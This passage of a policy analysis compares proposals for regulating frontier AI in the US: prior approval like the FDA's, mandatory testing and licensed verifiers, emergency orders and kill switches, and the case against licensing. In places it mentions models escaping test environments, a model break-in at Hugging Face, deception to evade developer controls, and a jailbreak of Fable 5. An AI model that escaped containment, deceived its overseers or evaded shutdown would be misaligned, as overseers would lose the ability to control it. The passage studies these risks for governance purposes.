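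A company stops testing a model when it is confident enough to release it. Suppose it would be satisfied with 90 percent confidence that the model cannot help an amateur make a weapon, while the regulator wants 99 percent. Without a veto, the company has no commercial reason to pay for the tests that would take it from 90 to 99. A veto gives it one, because it cannot earn anything from the model until it has run them. The regulator can also specify how to run the tests, since it can refuse an application that rests on poor ones. Most of the cost of approval therefore comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision.

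A company with more products on the way has a second reason to cooperate. Drug makers earn more from new medicines than from old ones, partly because patents expire, and they know the same agency will review their next medicines. A good reputation with that agency can improve the chance of approval and shorten the wait. AI developers probably depend on their newest models at least as much, so they should have the same incentive.

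AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) applies this reasoning to what a whole industry knows about its products. It cites Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The institute thinks AI systems may be opaque for a similar reason, and that giving companies a similar incentive could help. It also argues that fines do not have the same effect, because rich technology firms include them in their annual budgets. A company cannot budget in the same way for being unable to sell its product.

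The aftermath of the Fable 5 recall partly fits this account. Within 18 days, Anthropic had a new classifier and new promises to government testers ready. It might have done some of this anyway, but the timing suggests that losing the product motivated the company. However, a veto gives a company a reason to gather evidence only if the company knows what to gather. The theory takes that knowledge for granted, and the lack of a published standard puts it in doubt.

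Carpenter and Ezell have serious doubts about applying the system to AI. They take no position on whether approval is efficient even for drugs, and they say a simple copy of it would fit frontier AI badly. One difficulty is deciding when a model counts as new. Developers and customers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on selected data, or add scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Either can change how dangerous the model is. Requiring approval for every change would give the agency an impossible workload, but requiring it for only a few would let a company win approval for one version and sell something quite different.

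The same problem affects what officials can learn after release. The FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Officials may learn little about other copies of an AI model from an incident with one altered copy. The businesses that alter the models may also have less skill than the original developer and less access to the model, which makes it hard for them to test the altered version.

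Regulators also have to know that companies ran the tests they promised. Companies committed to 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed 26 of them five years later, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite. This reflects badly on the FDA, but it also supports the case for a power to refuse release, because the studies were to be done after approval, when the agency had already given up most of its leverage. Close supervision can also require a large staff. In banking, US agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

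A company might also hide a model altogether. Carpenter and Ezell think this is hard at the frontier for now, because training takes so much computing power that data center operators could notice it, and the expense keeps the number of developers small. Cheaper training would weaken both checks. They also question whether anyone can measure the risks, and a regulator's veto is worth little if the tests behind it are poor. They don't rule out approval, but think governments would have to learn how to do it, partly by trying other forms of AI regulation first.

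### Anthropic's proposal and the charge of self-interest

In June 2026, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework set out the law the company wanted. Its summary of the plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (also the title of an essay by Amodei), argues that transparency is "no longer sufficient" now that models can find thousands of serious software flaws, and that government should have more authority to stop dangerous deployments than current law or any bill then before Congress would provide.

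The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, but only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. This second condition exempts universities and start-ups. It also addresses the old suspicion that large companies ask for regulation in order to burden smaller rivals. However, a small firm could retrain a powerful open-weight model and remain exempt.

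Covered developers would have to deal with four risks:

- help with making biological weapons
- attacks on computer systems
- loss of control, when an AI system acts outside its developer's control
- automated AI research, which could make the other three worse

Companies would test for these dangers and publish summaries of the results and regular reports on their overall risk. Each would have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of its tests and reports. They would also have to protect model weights from theft, including by foreign states and the companies' own staff. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, which partly answers AI Now's objection that rich firms budget for fines.

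Under Anthropic's proposal, the government could "block or deter" deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. That wording is closer to an emergency order than to an approval rule. Anthropic also wanted safeguards against misuse of the power, and suggested legislators could start with a lighter version and strengthen it as models and evaluators improved.

Critics say the company's lobbying fell short of this. The draft bill it gave lawmakers in October would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the draft put Anthropic's business interests ahead of its professed concern for safety. He judged it much weaker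 than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, and said it arguably made a dangerous release legally harder to stop than before. That could happen if a narrow new power displaced the broad export powers Commerce had used in June. Hashim also feared that a weak law would use up Congress's willingness to act and prevent a stronger one.

Anthropic could defend itself by pointing to its framework, which warned from the start against "overly broad or heavy-handed" powers and recommended starting light. The company had also lost its main product for 18 days without receiving written reasons, so it had a fair complaint about unlimited discretion as well as a commercial one. This defense is harder to sustain because the June proposal promised authority beyond existing law, which the October draft did not provide if Hashim reads it correctly. Anthropic may have been trying to write something that could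 pass, and the text was only a discussion draft. Its motives matter less than the text, because legislators can take the June proposal and ignore the October one.

### What the bills would require

The oldest of the main bills is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers whose systems passed a computing-power threshold would have to take part. The department would look for weaknesses by attacking the models, and would also arrange third-party evaluations.

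Accounts of the bill differ on whether a model would have to meet safety criteria before release. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a ban on deployment until a system meets the bill's criteria, which would be prior approval. ObjectSecurity, a security company, describes a ban on deployment by developers that do not comply with the program, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. On that reading, a developer that handed over its model and answered the department's questions could release the model even after a bad result.

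The second reading fits the rest of the bill better. The bill's stated purpose is to give the U.S. Congress data and "data-driven options" for later oversight. It also asks the department for a plan that recommends standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, based on what the tests show about dangers such as self-replication and scheming. The department would have little need to plan for licensing if the bill already required it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, welcomes the plan in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* as a path to a permanent system. It notes that the plan would be due within 360 days and that even nationalization is among the options. The bill is best read as requiring tests and leaving the decision about approval for later.

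Senator Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require a developer to get approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in the AI policy newsletter *Transformer*. They say that this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The regulator would rely on independent verification organizations, private auditors that the government licenses to assess AI developers, rather than test models itself. Of the main bills, this one comes closest to the system that Carpenter and Ezell describe, because a company could not sell a model until the evidence satisfied someone outside the company.

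Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a discussion draft on December 2. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, internally or to the public. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft also covers internal use and the pace of AI development.

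The sponsors describe the bill slightly differently. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy says that companies should be able to show that they have "done their homework" before wide use, which places the burden on the developer. Jacobs emphasizes civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, which places the burden on officials. The draft does both, according to Hashim and his co-authors. Developers must meet the standards, but they do not need the secretary's approval, so a model can be released if the secretary does nothing. The draft would also address externalities directly by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

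| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Energy Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests | The department, with third parties | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | The developer takes part in the testing program | The regulator approves the model | The model meets government standards |
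| If officials do nothing | A developer that has complied may release | The model waits | The model ships |
| Kind of power | Compulsory testing | Prior approval | Power to block, including emergency orders |

A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would create an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to a model. By itself, that access would let the board test the model but not veto its release.

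Hashim and colleagues, who openly favor strong regulation, rank the SAFE draft above the MONITOR Act even though only the MONITOR Act requires approval. They give more weight to who does the testing and whether the government sets real standards. This is reasonable, because a regulator with a veto but no firm standard may approve every model it reviews, and strict standards can keep a dangerous model from being released even without a permit requirement.

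Their main complaint about the SAFE draft is its timetable. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other provisions would start after 18 months. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, most of the rules would not apply until September 2028. Until then, the law would amount to a power to issue emergency orders, based on less testing than its sponsors intend.

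### The Senate talks and the fight over state law

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, his fellow Republican Ted Cruz, and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Four days later Stan, relaying a Reuters report, wrote that negotiators wanted the bill to include a power to block unsafe models, impose a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm), and override state AI laws.

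Hawley and Blumenthal were also pressing for a vote on their own AI bill at the same time (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for legislation on catastrophic risks and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*).

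Overriding state laws may be harder to settle than the veto. California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models. A federal law could replace those working rules with a power that officials might seldom use. The September coalition told senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. Anthropic similarly would accept an override only if the federal law were at least as strong as the company's own framework, and only for the safety matters the law covered.

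ARI had made a related objection to an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act. It said the bill would override state laws immediately, while the federal system of private auditors would take years to build, and that developers would still decide whether to release dangerous models. The proposals had changed by December. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills, the MONITOR Act, the SAFE draft and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in force.

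These bills have little time left. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help Schiff, Beyer and Jacobs get hearings. But their bills will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto, and so far only the SAFE draft has a Republican sponsor.

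## The case for testing and audits without prior approval

OpenAI and the House sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want officials or government-licensed auditors to examine frontier models and publish or act on their findings, but would not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Supporters accept much of the case for a veto, including that developers should not be the only judges of their own products. They are less sure that anyone can reliably decide whether a model should be released.

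### Reasons to stop short of a veto

An approval rule needs a pass mark, but there is no agreed way to measure some of the gravest dangers. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines OpenAI's plan line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She finds no accepted measure of loss of control or of recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build more capable AI), and no agreed method of evaluation even for hacking and for chemical or biological weapons. An agency that had to decide anyway could refuse models whose risks it was unable to measure, or it could approve them on the basis of a weak test.

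Supporters would rather let methods for assessing AI safety develop than fix them in law. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act because it would license organizations to judge companies' safety plans instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, likewise argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods, while a statute would lock in a single method.

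This is a good argument against a fixed pass mark, but a weaker one against having a veto at all, because ignorance about a model's dangers is also a reason for caution. Under drug law, a product must wait when its dangers are unknown. Somebody has to bear the risk while the tests improve, and the middle position places more of it on the public, who get useful models sooner in return.

Supporters also expect testing and audits to bring most of the benefit without a power to block release. A company that knows an outsider will publish a serious flaw has a reason to fix it before customers, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers read about it. CAISI has tested models on roughly this basis since August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute and signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The arrangement is voluntary, and CAISI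 cannot use it to delay a launch.

The Fable 5 affair is mixed evidence for this approach. Government testers helped probe the model's safeguards before release, but the Commerce Department forced the model offline anyway. The testing produced useful knowledge, but no rule linked the results to the department's decision.

Many supporters would also let officials issue an emergency order to stop a model in the rare case where publicity was not enough. There is also a political argument. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and foreign rules, finds that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI failed, while more modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law.

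### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* on June 3, 2026, the day after President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. The plan recommends a stronger CAISI, a national framework built on existing state safety laws, and a wider effort to prepare the country for attacks and accidents.

The main difference from Trump's order is that testing would become compulsory. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit the most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI would measure what a model could do, check whether its safeguards worked and recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, since CAISI's job, in wording Khan quotes, would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would also have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

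Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Minor updates would not need a new evaluation, and developers could show a model to other outside testers before CAISI had finished.

The blueprint would also require annual audits, reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and better security for unreleased model weights. In return, Congress would override state laws on the same risks. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that the plan exceeded expectations "a lot", but that the details of implementation would matter.

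Khan thinks the evaluation is mandatory in name but closer to advisory in effect. A developer that rejected CAISI's advice would face embarrassment from disclosure and the threat of a lawsuit if the model later caused severe harm. She considers this workable for most of the framework but not for catastrophes, because a court award could not undo a biological attack. The deadline adds to the problem, since the rule would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. She suggests funding the center to match its workload or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. She grants that OpenAI's design keeps a single government censor from standing between a company and the public, which she regards as a legitimate aim.

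Several of Khan's other objections concern timing. Congress could override state laws on the day a bill took effect, but the tests, definitions and trained auditors would take years. The blueprint doesn't define "severe risk", although several duties depend on the phrase. She points to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, the government had still not decided which incidents companies must report.

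She also notes that each company would write its own safety framework, report on it and decide what to black out, with nobody to rule on disputed redactions. The annual auditor would check only whether the company had followed its own framework. The duty to report incidents would largely not cover open-weight models, because a developer cannot see what people do with downloaded weights.

Congress could fix most of these defects with better drafting, but OpenAI deliberately left out the power to stop a release.

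### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In the same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It included rules for frontier models and also covered workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.

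The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted the bill to override fewer state laws and give federal officials somewhat more power. On July 23, the two sponsors and four colleagues from both parties introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

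The new bill addressed some of the critics' objections. It cut the time for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours and added an emergency power to stop a model. It overrode state law only on disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports, but this narrower override had no expiry date. The sponsors also dropped some useful parts of the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the June draft had authorized $100 million a year and special hiring powers, while the July bill contained neither and never mentioned CAISI.

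A revision in November would leave stronger state laws in force. The July text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers, and a company in a higher tier also has the duties of the lower tiers.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
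| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Register with Commerce; publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

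A large developer must register before it builds or runs a frontier model. To register, it would file its name, addresses, main owners and contact details, and pay a fee. The text gives Commerce no ground for turning down a company that files honestly, so registration would not work like a license. The fine for failing to file is $10,000 a day, which is trivial for a company that spends billions.

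The incident rules are more demanding. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, or a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, even if nobody was hurt. The 72 hours start when the company has reason to believe one of these incidents has occurred. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as loss of control, though the July text does not define that term. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, responded to the break-in by seeking new language on containing models and a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

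### How licensed verifiers would work

The bill's most unusual feature is the independent verification organization. The yearly auditor checks whether a company has followed its safety framework, but the verifier would judge whether the framework is good enough. This answers one of Khan's objections to OpenAI's plan.

An organization that wanted a license as a verifier would send Commerce a plan listing its tests, methods, staff qualifications and way of keeping up with new technology. Commerce could grant the license only if it found the applicant independent of the AI industry and its plan adequate. It would have to revoke the license if the verifier departed seriously from the plan, lost its independence or fell behind the technology. A verifier could also lose its license if models it had passed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the company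 had ignored its advice.

Each very large developer would hire one of these organizations and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier would report to the company and Commerce at the same time, at least every six months. If it found a weakness, it would recommend corrective action. The company would then have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that was enough. The public would get a redacted copy of the report.

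The July text requires Commerce to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, but does not directly require the company to take the verifier's advice. The strength of the system would therefore depend heavily on officials who have not yet been appointed. Companies could be fined up to $1 million a day for denying access or failing to respond, but they might not be fined for a prompt reply that the verifier thought inadequate.

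The verifier's standard is also looser than it first appears, because it accepts safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model that sped up the search for new medicines could therefore pass with a higher chance of misuse than one that mostly wrote advertisements. This is a sensible way to handle trade-offs, but it requires a private organization to compare benefits such as new medicines with risks such as epidemics, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

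Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year after the first suitable license to hire a verifier. The emergency power would start at once, so for a year or more officials could stop a model without yet having the verifiers who were supposed to warn them about it.

### Emergency orders and the kill switch

The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The suspension could cover the whole model or only certain users and uses. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve the model helping with a weapon, engaging in serious misconduct without human oversight, or escaping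 control.

"Imminent" describes the risk, which must be "present or impending", so officials would not have to show that an attack was about to happen. A model might well qualify if it could already help an amateur make a pathogen and its developer was about to release it.

The secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. The company could demand a hearing, see the information behind the order and require the government to justify it. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and willful ones up to ten years in prison.

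These rules would have addressed most of Anthropic's complaints about the recall of Fable 5. The July text also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use an export letter for that purpose, though it might try to justify one on other grounds. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could find the same flaws, it would have been hard to show that the jailbreak of Fable 5 met the new standard.

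An order to stop a model also works only if somebody can carry it out. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce a bill on September 16 that would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. Representatives Lieu and Moran had their own proposal with the same aim.

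Some kind of shutdown switch already exists for models on a company's servers, since Anthropic turned off two models within hours. A legal requirement could still be useful if it made companies practice shutting down AI agents running on many machines at once. It would do little for open-weight models, because anyone skilled enough to run a copy could probably remove the switch. Requiring a switch also doesn't settle who may order its use, or on what evidence. Stanciuc reported that senators in both parties expected no AI bill to advance soon.

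### A danger found on day 29

Suppose a company gives outside testers a new model 30 days before its planned release. On day 29, a tester finds a series of prompts that gets the model to coach a beginner through a difficult step in making a pathogen. The prompts have worked once. The tester wants two more weeks and a biologist's help to find out whether the advice is correct.

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could warn a company and recommend a stronger filter, but the company could release the model the next day. If CAISI had completed its evaluation, the company would have to publish the finding and its response. If the evaluation was unfinished at the deadline, the company could release the model without penalty, and the plan does not specify whether it would have to disclose a result that CAISI had not yet confirmed. The plan therefore relies on the company to delay release out of caution,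 or at least out of fear of publicity and lawsuits.

The FRONTIER Act has no 30-day review, so suppose the tester works for the company's licensed verifier. If the verifier concluded on day 29 that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours, by day 32. The model might have been public for two days by then. If the verifier needed two more weeks to be sure, the 72 hours would not start until it reached a conclusion. It could still call officials before then, and the secretary could act on a preliminary judgment, but neither would have to.

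If the secretary serves a provisional order on day 33, the company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 73. The provisional order expires after 45 days, on day 78, which leaves five days to issue a final order. If the secretary misses that deadline, the company can put the model back on sale, and officials cannot issue another provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after a new finding.

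Prior approval of the kind in the MONITOR Act would keep the model off the market on day 30 without anyone having to prove anything, and the testers would get their two weeks. The public would lose two weeks of a useful model if the advice turned out to be wrong, but nobody outside the company would have received the advice if it was right. This protection depends on models staying off the market until the agency approves them. If the law approved models automatically after 30 days, as the 1938 drug act did with drugs after 60, the agency would have to refuse the model based on one result or allow its release.

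For a hosted model, the FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to prior approval if the verifier and the secretary act quickly. The public would be exposed for a few days, during which the company could watch for misuse and block the prompts involved. The difference is larger when officials hesitate, because people can keep using the model until officials decide, whereas prior approval would keep it unreleased.

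### When the weights are already public

The middle position is much weaker in this example if the company posts the model's weights for download on day 30. By the time an order arrives on day 33, thousands of people may have copies. Under the July text, an order also covers modified versions of the model and outsiders who knowingly act with the developer, but it does not clearly cover a stranger who downloaded the weights earlier and works alone.

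Supporters can answer that the secretary could issue an emergency order before the release, suspending a planned publication or even the model's training as soon as the risk was present. The bill also treats the release of a model's weights as a substantial change that calls for a new report on its risks. If officials knew on day 29 what the tester had found, they could stop the company that evening.

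But officials would have to know about the model, and the developer may publish its risk report at the same time as the weights. Only very large developers need a verifier, so a company with less than $5 billion in revenue could train and publish a dangerous model without one. In that case, officials might learn about the model only when the public did.

Congress could close much of this gap by requiring a month's notice before anyone published the weights of a frontier model. Officials would still bear the burden of proof, and a developer that heard nothing could publish. But if testers found a problem on day 29, it would cause the same trouble as before unless they could also extend the deadline. Letting them do so would bring the rule for open weights close to prior approval. A supporter of the middle position could reasonably accept this for open-weight models alone.

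## The case against government approval

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order under which developers could release advanced AI models only once they were "proven safe", like drugs at the FDA. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, soon softened the message, and Trump signed the order in June with a statement that it created no licensing requirement. Hassett's remark still drew quick replies from writers at think tanks that favor light regulation.

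Most of these writers would accept some government involvement. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026) asks Congress to give CAISI more money to evaluate models. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argues that the administration has no authority to compel testing but could run a voluntary program with its existing tools. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (Thierer and Chilson, 2026) calls it reasonable to give cybersecurity defenders early access to new models. All of these writers reject a rule that makes a developer wait for permission. Some of the arguments against such a rule, if correct, would defeat any version of it, while others are reasons to draft it narrowly.

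### A product with no single use

Regulators approve a drug for the uses listed on its label, but a frontier model has no such list. Thierer and Chilson note that the same model can read medical scans, detect fraud, match patients to clinical trials and find flaws in software. If an agency refused to approve a model because of one dangerous use, it would also block the harmless ones.

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson have opposed licensing since 2023, when they wrote *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Thierer works at the institute, and Chilson is a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission. Chilson also doubts that laboratory tests can reveal much about a technology that people will use in so many settings. In an article on the website of Encode AI, an advocacy group, he warns that approval would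 create "a false sense of security". *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, argues that a government certificate of safety would not mean much, because developers have full access to their own models and still cannot eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.

Some opponents of government approval would rather regulate what people do with a model. Much of the law for this already exists. Someone who breaks into a hospital's computers commits a crime whatever tool he uses, and a bank that turns down borrowers because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a model made the decision. Castro compares models to books and software. The law punishes fraud or defamation after publication and does not require an author to seek approval first. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants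 courts to apply existing common law, the rules judges have built up case by case, to new technology as far as possible.

As discussed earlier, a company cannot pay for a catastrophe larger than its own worth. Liability also requires a victim to show what caused the harm. If attackers used three different models and some free hacking tools against a hospital, the hospital may never learn which model mattered. Rules on use also come too late for dangers that arise in training. A firm that buys an AI bookkeeper can't tell whether the model would deceive it under some unusual condition, and can't fix the model if it would.

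Regulating uses can also be more burdensome than regulating models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. The bill would have required businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans and other services. An employer might have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

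The best reply to the objection about general-purpose use is that an agency does not have to certify a model as safe for everything. It could test only whether the model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen or break into a well-defended network, and the results would not depend on whether most customers are nurses or accountants. Hallucinations are a strong reason to doubt a certificate of general reliability, but a weaker reason to doubt a test for one dangerous skill. The objection therefore defeats a rule that copies the FDA's standard of "safe and effective", but not one limited to a few catastrophic abilities, if testers can measure those abilities well enough.

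### Defenses that work whoever has the model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether blocking a release protects anyone for long. They call licensing, export controls and bans on open-weight models "nonproliferation" because all are meant to limit how many people have a powerful technology. Nuclear nonproliferation is at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent. The methods for building models are widely known, and training gets cheaper every year. Koonin (2026), of Stanford's Hoover Institution, raises a similar problem of verification, arguing that regulating the domestic uses of AI is broadly feasible but that controls on frontier development are much harder to enforce.

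Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. They describe how this worked in cybersecurity. For years, anyone has been able to download fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs and find far more bugs than a person could. Governments did not restrict these tools. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. Software companies also paid outsiders to report flaws and got better at distributing patches.

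Similar defenses exist against biological weapons. An attacker who gets good instructions from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders and officials can track dangerous materials. These measures work whether the attacker learned the method from an AI model, a library or a colleague, while a veto stops working once someone steals the weights, trains a similar model or gets past the safeguards.

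Kapoor and Narayanan extended the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). The paper names three features that make an intervention "extraordinary" and so harder to justify: it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, it burdens companies that would not themselves commit the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government. The recall of Fable 5 had all three, while an approval law passed by Congress would have only the first two.

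Critics also warn that controls tend to grow. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities away from the public would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to hosted ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. Critics ask supporters of a veto where the restrictions would stop. A statute can set limits by listing the risks and powers it covers, though Congress could extend the list after the next scare.

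Kapoor and Narayanan concede points that leave some room for a short delay. They estimate that publicly available models trail frontier models by a few months at most. But defenders could use those months to fix the flaws a new model can find, as Anthropic intended when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations first. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that early government evaluations could give defenders time. They also expect a rough transition. When worms first spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites, and many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today.

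Resilience depends on government too. Agencies would have to fund defenses, coordinate with each other and pass on warnings quickly, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this. That weakens their alternative but hardly supports approval, since a government that struggles to protect hospitals might also struggle to run a competent AI agency. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) still called resilience the most neglected defense and said it "must become central". They expect highly capable models to stay widely available.

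A deeper disagreement is over how much evidence a government needs before it limits people's freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor say estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Forecasters' guesses can differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the state should not restrict people based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject. Carpenter and Ezell also list this kind of uncertainty, in which nobody knows the odds, among the reasons approval fits frontier AI badly.

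This argument is much stronger against a veto based on predictions of human extinction than against one based on hacking. After several models escaped their test environments, even a Cato Institute article called cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks "very much real", but added that existing government institutions were poorly equipped to evaluate them.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They accept that risk because they think AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and remain under human control. Someone who expects AI systems to escape human control will find resilience inadequate, because defenses against human criminals may not stop those systems.

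If an equally capable model were always available elsewhere on the same day, a veto would inconvenience one company's customers and protect nobody, so the case for resilience would be decisive against any veto. If the equivalent model arrived several months later, a veto could still delay access to an ability, and the case for resilience would be decisive only against a veto meant to keep that ability out of reach permanently. The length of the delay depends largely on foreign developers.

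### Small companies and open models

A review costs roughly the same whatever the size of the applicant. Suppose that tests, lawyers and paperwork cost $10 million per model. That is 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. Thierer and Chilson argue that large firms can also survive a delayed launch, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. AEI suggests that economists were less surprised than most people when Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023.

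Less competition could itself make AI more dangerous. When most businesses use the same software, one flaw exposes all of them, as happened with the worms that attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same problem if a few companies supply nearly all AI models. They add that outsiders would lose the deep access to advanced models that safety research requires.

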